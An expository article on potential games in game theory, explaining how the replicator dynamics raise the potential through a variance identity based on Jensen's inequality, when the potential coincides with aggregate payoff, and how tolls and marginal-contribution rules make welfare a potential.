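# Aggregate payoff as a Lyapunov function for learning in potential games, and the role of Jensen's inequality

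## Potential games, learning rules, Lyapunov functions and Jensen's inequality

In game theory, a potential game is one in which a single function, the potential, captures every player's incentive to change strategy. When one player switches, the potential changes by exactly the amount that player gains or loses. Standard models of road traffic and some basic models of population genetics are potential games. If players switch one at a time, and only when doing so raises their own payoff, each switch raises the potential, so play cannot cycle. The case where everyone adjusts at once is harder, and analyzing it uses two tools from outside game theory, Lyapunov functions and Jensen's inequality.

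These arguments predate the term "potential game". In *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015), the economist William Sandholm traces them to a 1956 analysis of highway congestion by Beckmann and colleagues and to work in population genetics from the same decade. Robert Rosenthal studied congestion games with finitely many players in 1973. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition for finitely many players in 1996, and Sandholm later extended it to populations so large that no single member affects the outcome.

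### Strategies, populations and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone chooses. In a simple example, two players each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both play A, 1 if both play B, and 0 if their choices differ. This is a common-payoff game because the players receive the same payoff in every outcome.

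A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each available strategy. A pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one of them. Players then compare expected payoffs. Against an opponent who plays A with probability x, the expected payoff is 2x from playing A and 1 − x from playing B.

The same numbers describe a large population. Suppose that very many people each use a pure strategy and meet in pairs at random, and let x now stand for the share of them who play A. Strategy A still pays 2x and strategy B still pays 1 − x. The average payoff across the whole population is

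x · 2x + (1 − x)(1 − x) = 2x² + (1 − x)².

A population state lists the shares of all strategies in the population. In a population game, each person's payoff depends on their own strategy and on the distribution of everyone else's. Random matching is one way to get such a game. Another is commuters choosing among routes, since each driver's delay depends on how many others take the same streets.

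A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a population, this means that every strategy in use pays at least as much as every other strategy. The A/B game has three equilibria. In two of them, everyone plays the same strategy, either A or B, and a lone deviator would get nothing. In the third, one third of the population plays A, and both strategies pay 2/3.

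### Potentials for finitely many players

Write uᵢ for the payoff of player i and s₋ᵢ for the choices of all the other players. An exact potential is a function P of everyone's choices such that

uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) = P(a, s₋ᵢ) − P(b, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i, every pair of strategies a and b open to that player, and every s₋ᵢ. The left side is what player i gains by playing a instead of b while the others stay put, and the right side is the change in P. The function P carries no index i, and this is the whole force of the definition: the same P has to work for everyone. A version for strategies that vary over a continuous interval appears in *Parameterized Methods for Game Dynamics* (2026), with derivatives in place of differences.

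In a common-payoff game the shared payoff is itself a potential, so P equals 2, 1 or 0 in the two-player A/B game. A potential can also exist when the players' payoffs differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Sandholm (2007) uses in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. A player who switches from cooperation to defection gains exactly 1, whatever the other player does. The number of defectors is therefore a potential, and it is highest when both players defect, which is the outcome with the lowest joint payoff.

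Sandholm (2000) observes in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* that in all of Monderer and Shapley's potential games, each player's payoff is the sum of a part that all players share and a part that the player's own choice cannot affect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shared part is the number of defectors. The other part is 2 if the opponent cooperates and −1 if the opponent defects, and it has no bearing on what the player should do because the player cannot change it.

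Many games have no potential of any kind. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two players' coins show the same face, and the other wins if they differ. From any outcome, the loser gains by turning over their own coin, and four such turns bring the players back to the starting outcome. Matching pennies therefore has no potential, because a potential would have to rise at every turn and still end at its starting value.

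Two looser definitions are common. With a weighted potential, the change in the function equals the player's gain times a fixed positive number, which may differ between players. With an ordinal potential, the change and the gain need only have the same sign. In *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026), the test for an ordinal potential is that the game has no closed chain of single-player switches in which no mover loses and at least one gains, like the loop in matching pennies. A finite game that passes the test has at least one pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. "Potential" without a qualifier usually means the exact kind.

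### Potentials for a continuous population

In a population of infinitely many people, one person's switch does not move the shares at all, so the finite definition has no change to measure. Sandholm replaces the differences by derivatives. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the population state and Fᵢ(x) the payoff to strategy i in that state. The game is a potential game if there is a continuously differentiable function f with

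∂f/∂xᵢ (x) = Fᵢ(x) for every strategy i.

The payoffs are the gradient of f. If a small group of size ε moves from strategy j to strategy i, f changes by about ε(Fᵢ − Fⱼ), the group's size times each mover's gain. This condition determines f up to an added constant.

Taking the derivative of f with respect to xᵢ alone means adding people to strategy i without removing them from any other strategy, so Sandholm defines payoffs for populations slightly larger or smaller than size one. Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, avoid this extension by requiring that, along any path the population may take, the change in f equals the integral over time of Σᵢ ẋᵢFᵢ(x), where ẋᵢ is the rate at which share i is changing. The two versions agree wherever the gradient of f equals the payoffs.

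If payoffs are smooth, we can test whether a game is a potential game without finding f. The test is whether extra people on strategy i affect the payoff to strategy j exactly as much as extra people on j affect the payoff to i. Sandholm calls this externality symmetry. Traffic passes the test because, when two routes share a street, an additional car on either route delays drivers on the other by the same amount, since the delay arises on the shared street.

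In the A/B game, write x_A and x_B for the two shares. The payoffs are 2x_A and x_B, and the function x_A² + x_B²/2 has exactly these derivatives. With x on A and 1 − x on B, the potential is

f(x) = x² + (1 − x)²/2,

which is half the average payoff. The proportionality is special. In most congestion games, for instance, the potential and the average payoff are unrelated.

| Share on A | A pays | B pays | Average payoff | Potential |
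|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The equilibrium at one third exists only because each person is a negligible share of the population. Suppose instead that the population had 300 members, 100 of them on A, and that, for simplicity, people could also meet themselves. Both strategies would have a payoff of 200/300. If someone switched from B to A, 101 people would be on A and its payoff would rise to 202/300, so the switch would be worth making. Sandholm uses a similar coordination game to show that the finite and continuous theories differ, since his evenly split population is in equilibrium when it is infinite but not when it is finite.

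### Learning rules and the replicator dynamics

A learning rule specifies how players revise their strategies in response to payoffs. It may be a program in artificial agents or a model of how people or animals behave. For a large population, Jeng and Martins write the rule as a set of rates, one for each pair of strategies i and j, at which people who use i switch to j. The flow into each strategy minus the flow out of it gives a differential equation for the share of people who use that strategy.

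The best-known equation of this kind is the replicator dynamics, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in biology in 1978:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − F̄(x)), where F̄(x) = Σⱼ xⱼFⱼ(x) is the average payoff.

A strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Biologists interpret payoffs as rates of reproduction, while economists interpret the growth as imitation. Suppose that each person occasionally observes a randomly chosen member of the population and, if that member is doing better, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. People then switch from j to i at the rate xᵢxⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ) when i has the higher payoff, and from i to j at the rate xᵢxⱼ(Fⱼ − Fᵢ) when j does. In both cases the net flow from j to i is xᵢxⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ), and summing over all j gives the rate of change of xᵢ, which is xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄).

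For the A/B game the equation reduces to

ẋ = x(1 − x)(3x − 1).

When half the population plays A, the payoff to A is 1 and the average payoff is 3/4, so A's share grows at the rate 1/8. The right side is zero at x = 0, 1/3 and 1. These are rest points, meaning states that the dynamics do not leave.

In the A/B game the rest points are the three Nash equilibria, but in other games a rest point can fail to be a Nash equilibrium. Imitation cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses. A population of cooperators who meet in pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore stays at rest under the replicator dynamics, although a defector would earn more than any of them. Under a rule that the transport researcher M. J. Smith proposed in 1984, a person picks the alternative from a list of all strategies instead of from other people's behaviour, so unused strategies can appear.

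The replicator equation also describes a fixed set of players, each adjusting a mixed strategy. The xᵢ are one player's probabilities, and Fᵢ is the expected payoff of strategy i against the others' current mixed strategies. This is the form closest to machine learning. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) describes the replicator dynamics as the continuous-time limit of multiplicative weights. In each round of multiplicative weights, the player multiplies each strategy's probability by a factor that depends on its payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

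### Lyapunov functions

The equations of learning are nonlinear, and Sandholm notes in the 2015 chapter that explicit formulas for their solutions are almost never available. Lyapunov functions make it possible to reason about where a system goes without solving for its path. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state, and that number moves in only one direction along every path of the system. For example, the height of a ball rolling downhill never increases, so we can rule out every destination higher than its starting point without computing its motion.

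Which direction counts as the right one is a matter of convention. Players who seek high payoffs push a potential up, so the ball in a potential game rolls uphill, and a Lyapunov function is then a function f with

d/dt f(x(t)) ≥ 0 along every path x(t).

An increasing Lyapunov function f is strict if its time derivative is zero only at rest points, so that f rises whenever the state is moving. Much of computer science uses costs instead of payoffs, which reverses the signs. Piliouras and colleagues, for example, write the replicator dynamics with a minus in front, so that a strategy with above-average cost shrinks and the desirable states are minima of the potential. Control engineers also prefer decreasing Lyapunov functions. Subtracting an increasing function from its maximum gives a decreasing one, and Jeng and Martins build their Lyapunov function partly from such a difference.

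Some dynamics have no strict Lyapunov function. Under the replicator dynamics in standard rock-paper-scissors, where wins and losses are equal in size, the population shares of the three strategies cycle around the state where each share is one third. Whenever the population returns to an earlier state, any function of the state returns to its earlier value, so no such function can keep increasing along the cycle.

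### Jensen's inequality

Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, compares the average of a function's values with the function's value at the average. A function φ is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. For a convex φ, any numbers a₁, …, aₙ, and any non-negative weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to one,

φ(Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢφ(aᵢ).

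The inequality reverses for a concave function, whose graph bends downward. The logarithm is concave, and squaring is convex.

In the A/B game with half the population on each strategy, the payoffs are 1 and 0.5. The mean of their squares is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, and the square of their mean is 0.75² = 0.5625. The difference, 0.0625, is the variance of the payoffs, as it always is when the function in Jensen's inequality is the square. With population shares as weights, the variance is zero exactly when every strategy in use has the same payoff, which is also the condition for a rest point of the replicator dynamics.

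### Three claims about learning

A potential, a learning rule and a starting state raise three separate questions, and a yes to one of them does not settle the others. For the A/B game the corresponding claims are these:

1. The function rises. As the shares change, x² + (1 − x)²/2 never falls.
2. Play converges. The share on A approaches a single value as time goes on.
3. The limit is the global maximizer. That value is x = 1, where the potential reaches its highest level, and not 0 or 1/3.

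## When the potential is the aggregate payoff, and when it is not

In the A/B game the potential is half the average payoff, so whatever raises one raises the other. Sandholm (2000) gives a general condition for this proportionality. Without proportionality, the potential can rise while the average payoff falls.

### Homogeneous payoffs

A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its arguments by a positive number t multiplies its value by tᵏ. The payoff 2x_A has degree 1, since doubling the number of people on A doubles it. A constant payoff has degree 0, and a delay proportional to the square of traffic has degree 2. By Sandholm's lemma, if every strategy's payoff in a potential game is homogeneous of the same degree k, and k is not −1, then the aggregate payoff divided by k + 1 is a potential for the game.

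The proof differentiates the aggregate payoff, F̄(x) = Σⱼ xⱼFⱼ(x), with respect to the share on one strategy. The product rule gives

∂F̄/∂xᵢ = Fᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ.

Because the game has a potential, externality symmetry holds, and we can replace ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ by ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ. The sum becomes Σⱼ xⱼ ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions says that this equals kFᵢ. (To see why, differentiate Fᵢ(tx) = tᵏFᵢ(x) with respect to t and set t = 1.) Hence

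∂F̄/∂xᵢ = Fᵢ + kFᵢ = (k + 1)Fᵢ,

and dividing by k + 1 leaves a function whose derivatives are the payoffs, which is the definition of a potential.

Suppose a few newcomers join the population and play strategy i. In the product rule, the term Fᵢ is what each newcomer earns, and the sum is how much each one changes the combined payoff of the people already there. In an arbitrary game, this change can have any size and either sign. With homogeneous payoffs and a potential, it is always k times the newcomer's own payoff. In the A/B game with half the population on each strategy, a newcomer to A earns 1 and adds 1 to the combined payoff of the others, so the total rises by 2.

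So when a small group of size ε moves from strategy j to strategy i, the aggregate payoff changes by about ε(k + 1)(Fᵢ − Fⱼ). If k > −1, a switch raises the aggregate payoff exactly when it benefits the people who switch. Any learning rule that increases the potential, as a large class of rules does, therefore also increases the aggregate payoff.

The restriction on k matters. Suppose each strategy carries a fixed sum of money that its users share equally, so that the payoff to strategy i is aᵢ/xᵢ, which has degree −1. The game has a potential, Σ aᵢ ln xᵢ, but the aggregate payoff is not one, because it is constant as long as every strategy is used. When the degree is below −1, the aggregate payoff is a negative multiple of the potential. With payoffs 1/xᵢ², for example, the aggregate payoff is Σ 1/xᵢ and the potential is −Σ 1/xᵢ, so every profitable switch lowers the aggregate payoff.

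### Common-payoff matching and equally sensitive roads

Sandholm's two main families of homogeneous potential games both have k ≥ 0. In one family, players meet at random to play a common-payoff game. With a single population and two players per match, payoffs are linear in the population shares, so k = 1, which explains the factor of one half in the A/B game. If the game has r roles and a separate population fills each one, the payoff to a strategy depends on products of shares from the other r − 1 populations. Then k = r − 1, and the potential is the aggregate payoff divided by r.

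The other family consists of congestion games in which all roads are equally sensitive to traffic. The cost elasticity of a road with u drivers and delay c(u) is u·c′(u)/c(u), roughly the percentage by which the delay grows when traffic grows by one percent. If every road has the same constant elasticity η, every delay has the form αu^η, where α may differ between roads. Payoffs are then homogeneous of degree η. On every road, an additional driver who experiences a delay of c adds a total of ηc to the other drivers' delays.

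For example, suppose a population of drivers of total mass one chooses between two roads, where a mass u of drivers causes a delay of u on the first road and 2u on the second. Drivers stop switching when two thirds of them use the first road, since both delays then equal 2/3. If a mass x uses the first road, the total delay is x² + 2(1 − x)², which is also lowest at x = 2/3.

Equal elasticity is a strong requirement. The travel time on a real road is usually the time it takes when empty plus a part that grows with traffic, so its elasticity is not constant.

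### Three ways the link can fail

The potential of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the previous section was highest where the joint payoff was lowest. The same thing happens in a large population. Suppose two cooperators who meet earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. If a share x of the population cooperates and people meet in pairs at random, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, so a defector always earns 1 + x more than a cooperator.

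Sandholm points out that every game with one population and two strategies has a potential, because the states lie on a line and the difference between the two payoffs can be integrated along it. Here, if d = 1 − x is the share of defectors, the potential is 2d − d²/2 plus a constant. The average payoff is 1 + 3x − x².

| Share of defectors | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Average payoff | Potential |
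|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 3/2 | 3 | 9/4 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |

As defection spreads, the potential keeps rising while the average payoff keeps falling, from 3 to 1. The lemma does not apply because this game cannot satisfy both of its conditions together. Written as 3x_C and 5x_C + x_D, the payoffs are homogeneous of degree 1, but externality symmetry fails because extra cooperators raise the payoff to defection while extra defectors leave the payoff to cooperation unchanged. Sandholm's construction rewrites each payoff in terms of that strategy's own share, as 3x_C and 5 − 4x_D. These have the same values whenever the shares sum to one, and they satisfy externality symmetry, but the constant 5 means the payoff to defection is no longer homogeneous.

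A road network can fail in a milder way. The standard example, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads between the same two towns. The fixed road always takes one hour, and the variable road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The elasticities are 0 and 1, so the lemma again does not apply. The potential is −(1 − x) − x²/2, and the total travel time is (1 − x) + x².

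At an even split, the variable road takes half an hour, and drivers on the fixed road want to switch. As they do, the potential rises from −5/8 to −1/2 and the total travel time rises from 3/4 to 1. The first driver to switch saves half an hour but adds a total of half an hour to the other drivers' travel times. Each later switch saves the driver less time and delays the others more. Once everyone has switched, the variable road takes as long as the fixed road.

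Differences in fixed delay alone can make an equilibrium inefficient. Suppose two roads have delays of u and u + 1/2 hours, where u is the share of drivers on that road. In equilibrium, three quarters of the drivers choose the shorter road and the total travel time is 0.75. The lowest possible total, about 0.72, occurs when five eighths choose it. *Social Optimality and Cooperation in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2002) shows that equilibria are optimal for every choice of fixed delays only when delays grow with the logarithm of traffic.

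The logarithm works because an extra driver adds the same total delay for the others on every road. If the delay on a road is a + b ln u, with the same b on every road, that added delay is u · (b/u) = b, so it doesn't affect which road a driver ought to take. These payoffs are not homogeneous, so Sandholm's condition is sufficient but not necessary for switching to raise the total payoff.

The remaining failure needs no change in incentives at all. Adding a term that a player cannot influence leaves the potential intact, but it can change which outcome is best for the players. Milchtaich (2023), in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games*, gives a pair of two-player games that have the same potential. With the strategies renamed A and B, they are:

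| Outcome | Potential | Payoffs in game I | Payoffs in game II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 3 | 3 each | 0 each |
| Both play B | 1 | 0 each | 1 each |
| One plays A, one plays B | 0 | A gets −1, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets −3 |

In both games the potential is highest when both play A. That is the best outcome for the players in game I, but in game II both would be better off playing B. If a large population played game II in random pairs, starting from an even split, the average payoff would be 0 for strategy A and −1 for strategy B. Strategy A would spread until everyone earned 0, although everyone would earn 1 if all played B. Sandholm observes more generally that his convergence results still hold when such terms are added, but his efficiency results do not.

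### Fisher's theorem

The idea that selection raises the average comes from biology. In 1930 Ronald Fisher proposed his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which says that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, caution that Fisher gave no rigorous mathematical formulation and that "genetic variance" needs careful definition.

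In the simplest version, each type i reproduces at a constant rate cᵢ. Under the replicator dynamics, the mean rate then increases at a speed equal to the variance of the rates across the population, Σ xᵢcᵢ² − (Σ xᵢcᵢ)². If half the population reproduces at rate 1 and half at rate 2, the mean is 1.5 and is rising at a speed of 0.25.

In organisms that carry two copies of each gene, let aᵢⱼ be the fitness of an individual with variants i and j. In the basic model it does not matter which parent supplied which variant, so the fitness matrix is symmetric (aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ). The two variants receive the same payoff, the fitness of the individual that carries them, so they play a common-payoff game. The mean fitness now rises at twice the variance. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the values of k + 1 for payoffs of degree 0 and degree 1. Sandholm identifies Fisher's theorem as the special case of his own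 result with one population, linear payoffs and the replicator dynamics.

When the matrix is not symmetric, one type may gain from an encounter in which the other loses. Bratus and colleagues split the fitness matrix A into a symmetric part B = (A + Aᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part C = (A − Aᵀ)/2, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The mean fitness depends on B alone, because in the average over all encounters every gain recorded in C meets an equal loss. The growth of each type, though, depends on both parts. Differentiating the mean fitness along the replicator dynamics gives

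d/dt F̄ = 2 [Var(Bx) + Cov(Bx, Cx)],

with the variance and covariance taken across the population. The variance is never negative, but the covariance can be negative and large enough to outweigh it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with half the population cooperating, the variance is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.625, so the average payoff is falling at a speed of 0.75.

Mean fitness can also fall in games without a dominant strategy. In a hypercycle, each type helps the next one in a closed loop to reproduce. Bratus and colleagues study a loop of three types with strengths 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. Its stable equilibrium has shares of 0.327, 0.280 and 0.393 and a mean fitness of about 0.098. The highest mean fitness, about 0.101, occurs at shares of 0.269, 0.385 and 0.346. A population that starts at this maximum moves to the equilibrium, so its mean fitness falls slightly.

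### Redesigning payoffs: tolls and marginal contributions

Someone who can change the payoffs can make the aggregate payoff a potential by design. The recipe is to give each player the derivative of the total:

new payoff to i = ∂F̄/∂xᵢ = Fᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ.

Each player then receives the original payoff plus the effect of their choice on everyone else's payoffs. F̄ is a potential for the new game because its derivatives are the new payoffs. This holds even if the original game is not homogeneous and has no potential.

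On a road network, the recipe is to charge a toll of u·c′(u) on each road, equal to the delay that one more driver causes the others. On Pigou's variable road the toll is x, so a driver there bears 2x in time and toll combined, compared with 1 on the fixed road. The two are equal at x = 1/2, where the total travel time is 3/4. The potential of the tolled game is minus the total travel time. This total excludes tolls because they are payments from drivers to the planner.

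Sandholm, in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, generalises the toll to a family with one parameter, the elasticity threshold η, which can be any number above −1. The price of a road with cost elasticity η(u) is

c(u) · (η(u) − η)/(1 + η).

Drivers pay a toll on roads more sensitive than the threshold and receive a subsidy on less sensitive roads. For any threshold η, the new game has the original aggregate payoff divided by 1 + η as a potential. A threshold of 0 gives the toll u·c′(u). On Pigou's roads, a threshold of 1 means no toll on the variable road and a subsidy of 1/2 on the fixed road, and the drivers again split evenly. With a threshold of 1/3, at the even split, each driver on the variable road pays 1/4, each driver on the fixed road receives 1/4, and the planner breaks even.

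The planner needs to know only how each road's delay responds to traffic and how many drivers are currently on it, not how many people want to travel or which routes they take. Sandholm's guarantee that drivers reach the best allocation from any starting point also requires that delays not be too concave in traffic, specifically that u·c″(u) > −2c′(u). Without this condition, the aggregate payoff is still a potential but may have several local peaks.

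Finitely many agents call for a discrete version. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) describes the marginal-contribution rule, under which agent i receives

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(a without i),

where W is the total welfare that the designer wants to maximise. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does. When agent i changes action, therefore, Uᵢ and W change by the same amount, and W is an exact potential.

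Suppose two robots can each guard one of two sites, worth 5 and 2, and a second guard at the same site adds nothing. If each robot's payoff is its marginal contribution to welfare, then when both guard the site worth 5, each gets 0, because the other would guard it anyway. Either robot can gain 2 by moving, which raises welfare from 5 to 7. If guards at the same site instead share its value equally, each gets 2.5, neither gains by moving to the site worth 2, and welfare stays at 5.

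Under equal sharing, unlike under marginal contributions, the payoffs always add up to the welfare. With both robots at the better site, the marginal contributions add up to 0 while the welfare is 5. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) states that the Shapley value, which reduces to equal sharing here, is the only rule of its kind whose payoffs always sum to the total. A designer who wants welfare as the potential must usually accept payoffs that don't always add up to the welfare.

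Giving every agent the whole of W as its payoff also makes W a potential, and it creates the same incentives as marginal contributions. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) notes that the two designs have the same price of anarchy, a measure of how far the worst equilibrium falls short of the best outcome. In *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?*, Meir and Parkes explain that with finitely many drivers, marginal tolls always keep the best allocation as an equilibrium but may also allow worse equilibria, even when delays are linear. They prove that all equilibria are close to optimal when there are many drivers.

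### Players who care about the total

Tolls would be unnecessary if players took the total into account of their own accord. Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, models this with a weight r between 0 and 1. Each player maximises (1 − r) times their own payoff plus r times the aggregate payoff f. If the original game has a potential P, the new game has the potential

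Pᵣ = (1 − r)P + rf,

which moves from the original potential at r = 0 to the aggregate payoff at r = 1. One might expect the total to improve steadily as r grows, but Milchtaich shows that it can get worse.

In one of his examples, two players each use either resource 1 alone or any two of resources 2, 3 and 4. With t users, resource 1 costs each of them t + 9, resource 2 costs t + 2.5, and resources 3 and 4 cost 2t + 1 each. Selfish players end up with one using resources 2 and 3 and the other using resources 2 and 4. Each has a cost of 7.5, and the total of 15 is the lowest possible.

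Once r reaches 0.75, there is another equilibrium, in which one player uses resource 1 at a cost of 10 and the other uses resources 3 and 4 at a cost of 6, for a total of 16. The player on resource 1 could save 1.5 by moving to resources 2 and 3, but this would raise the other player's cost by 2. A selfish player would move, so this state is not an equilibrium among selfish players. A player who gives the other's costs a weight of 0.75 or more would stay. Reaching the total of 15 would require both players to move at once.

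The total cannot fall in this way if play sits at the global maximizer of the potential both before and after the change in r. Let yᵣ maximise Pᵣ and yₛ maximise Pₛ, with r smaller than s. Expanding the definitions gives

(1 − r)[Pₛ(yᵣ) − Pₛ(yₛ)] + (1 − s)[Pᵣ(yₛ) − Pᵣ(yᵣ)] = (s − r)[f(yᵣ) − f(yₛ)].

Each bracket on the left is the value at some state minus the maximum, so neither can be positive. Therefore f(yᵣ) is at most f(yₛ), and the total is at least as high under the greater weight.

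Milchtaich's 2023 paper extends the condition to games without a potential. It considers the players moving one at a time from a state y to a state x, adds up each player's gain from their own move, and averages this sum over all the orders in which they could move. The state y is globally stable if the average is negative for every other x, and weakly so if it is never positive. In a potential game the sum is P(x) − P(y) in every order, so the weakly stable states are the global maximizers of the potential. If the equilibria at both weights are at least weakly stable, greater concern for the total payoff cannot lower it.

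This notion of stability concerns only incentives, and stability under a learning rule cannot replace it. In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) analysed symmetric games with three strategies in which the players' own payoffs fall as they become more altruistic, even though the equilibria are stable under the replicator dynamics.

For congestion games with finitely many players, the 2021 paper gives a condition on the available choices that rules out the problem, provided the marginal social cost of each resource never falls as its use grows. For any two states with different loads, some player in the first state must be able to switch so that the load on every resource stays between its values in the two states. Every equilibrium then maximises the potential. The example with four resources violates this condition. In congestion games with a continuous population,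 such as Pigou's roads, putting more weight on the total never raises the total cost at equilibrium.

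## Why the potential rises in continuous time

Tolls and marginal contributions can make the aggregate payoff a potential, but this helps only if learning raises the potential. Under the replicator dynamics in continuous time, the potential cannot fall, even when all players adjust at once. The definition of a potential does not guarantee this by itself, because it covers only the case in which one player switches while the others stay put. If the others are also adjusting, their changes affect the player's payoff, and a switch that looked profitable could turn out to be a loss.

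### The variance identity

Let f be the potential of a game with one large population. By the chain rule, f changes along any path at the rate Σᵢ ẋᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ. The derivatives of f are the payoffs, so

df/dt = Σᵢ ẋᵢFᵢ.

Under the replicator dynamics, ẋᵢ = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄), and therefore

df/dt = Σᵢ xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)Fᵢ = Σᵢ xᵢFᵢ² − F̄².

The first term is the mean of the squared payoffs, weighted by population shares, and the second is the square of the mean payoff. Squaring is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the first term is at least as large as the second. The potential rises at a rate equal to their difference, which is the variance of payoffs across the population.

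The variance is zero only when every strategy in use has the same payoff. That is also the condition for a rest point of the replicator dynamics, so f is a strict Lyapunov function.

In the A/B game with half the population on each strategy, the payoffs are 1 and 1/2, and their variance is 0.0625. The potential x² + (1 − x)²/2 has slope 3x − 1, which is 1/2 at the even split. The share on A is growing at the rate 1/8, so the potential is rising at 1/2 × 1/8 = 0.0625, which equals the variance. The average payoff is twice the potential, so it is rising at 0.125, twice the variance.

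The variance also equals the sum of xᵢxⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)² over all pairs of strategies. *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (Bournez and Cohen, 2018) gives the identity in this form. When people learn by imitation, the net flow from strategy j to strategy i is xᵢxⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ), and each person who switches gains Fᵢ − Fⱼ. Each term in the sum is the flow times the gain, which is never negative, so no pair of strategies can lower the potential.

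### Several players with mixed strategies

With finitely many players, the function to follow is the expected potential Φ, the average of P when each player draws a strategy at random from their own mixed strategy. Write Φ(a, x₋ᵢ) for its value when player i plays a for certain and the others keep their mixed strategies x₋ᵢ. Averaging the definition of the potential over the others' random choices gives

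uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) = Φ(a, x₋ᵢ) − Φ(b, x₋ᵢ).

For player i, the payoffs and the values of Φ therefore differ by an amount that is the same for all of i's strategies. This amount drops out of the rate of change because the growth rates of i's probabilities sum to zero. What remains is

dΦ/dt = Σᵢ Varᵢ,

where Varᵢ is the variance of player i's expected payoffs across the strategies that i uses, with i's own probabilities as weights.

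In continuous time, simultaneous changes do not prevent Φ from rising. Over a short interval of length h, each player's own adjustment changes Φ by an amount proportional to h, while the joint effect of two players' adjustments is proportional to h² and becomes negligible as h shrinks. With updates of a fixed size, the joint effects do not vanish in this way.

Suppose two players of the A/B game each play A with probability 1/2. Each player's two actions have expected payoffs of 1 and 1/2, with a variance of 0.0625, so Φ rises at a rate of 2 × 0.0625 = 0.125. In this version the shared payoff is the potential, so the players' expected payoff, now 0.75, rises at the same rate.

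### An application to radio transmitters

*Dynamic Power Allocation Games in Parallel Multiple Access Channels* (Mertikopoulos, Belmega and colleagues, 2010) applies this argument to transmitters that share a wireless network. Each transmitter k divides a fixed amount of power Pₖ among several receiving nodes, such as base stations, that operate on separate frequency bands. Its payoff is its data rate per unit of bandwidth, which falls when other transmitters send more power to the same nodes.

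The power shares take the place of probabilities, but the payoff is not linear in them, so the payoff from using a single node cannot guide learning as it does in an ordinary game. Mertikopoulos and colleagues instead put each node's marginal payoff, the gain from sending it slightly more power, into the replicator equation. A transmitter can calculate this from its own channel quality and data rate, without knowing what the other transmitters are doing.

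They adopt the convention of physics, where stable states are minima, so a player's gain equals a fall in the potential. Let vₖₐ be the marginal payoff of node a to transmitter k, pₖₐ the power that k sends there, and v̄ₖ the average of k's marginal payoffs with power shares as weights. Then

dΦ/dt = −Σₖ Pₖ [Σₐ (pₖₐ/Pₖ) vₖₐ² − v̄ₖ²] ≤ 0

by Jensen's inequality. The middle lines of the printed derivation are missing the minus sign, although the conclusion is right. For a transmitter that splits one unit of power evenly between nodes with marginal payoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04. The potential falls at that rate, while the formula as printed would have it rise.

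According to the paper, the inequality is strict if each transmitter sends power to every node and its marginal payoffs all differ. But a weaker condition is enough, because the potential falls whenever at least one transmitter uses two nodes with different marginal payoffs.

### Positive correlation

The equation df/dt = Σᵢ ẋᵢFᵢ holds for every learning rule, because its derivation does not use the replicator dynamics. The potential therefore rises under any rule that makes this sum positive whenever the mix of strategies is changing. Sandholm calls this condition positive correlation. Because the rates of change ẋᵢ add up to zero, the sum equals the number of strategies times the covariance between the rates of change and the payoffs.

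Geometrically, the direction of motion must form an acute angle with the payoff vector. In a potential game that vector is the gradient of f, so the population moves uphill, though not necessarily by the steepest route. With several populations, Sandholm requires only that the inner products of each population's motion with its payoffs have a positive sum. One population may then move against its own payoffs for a while, provided that the other populations' terms outweigh its negative one.

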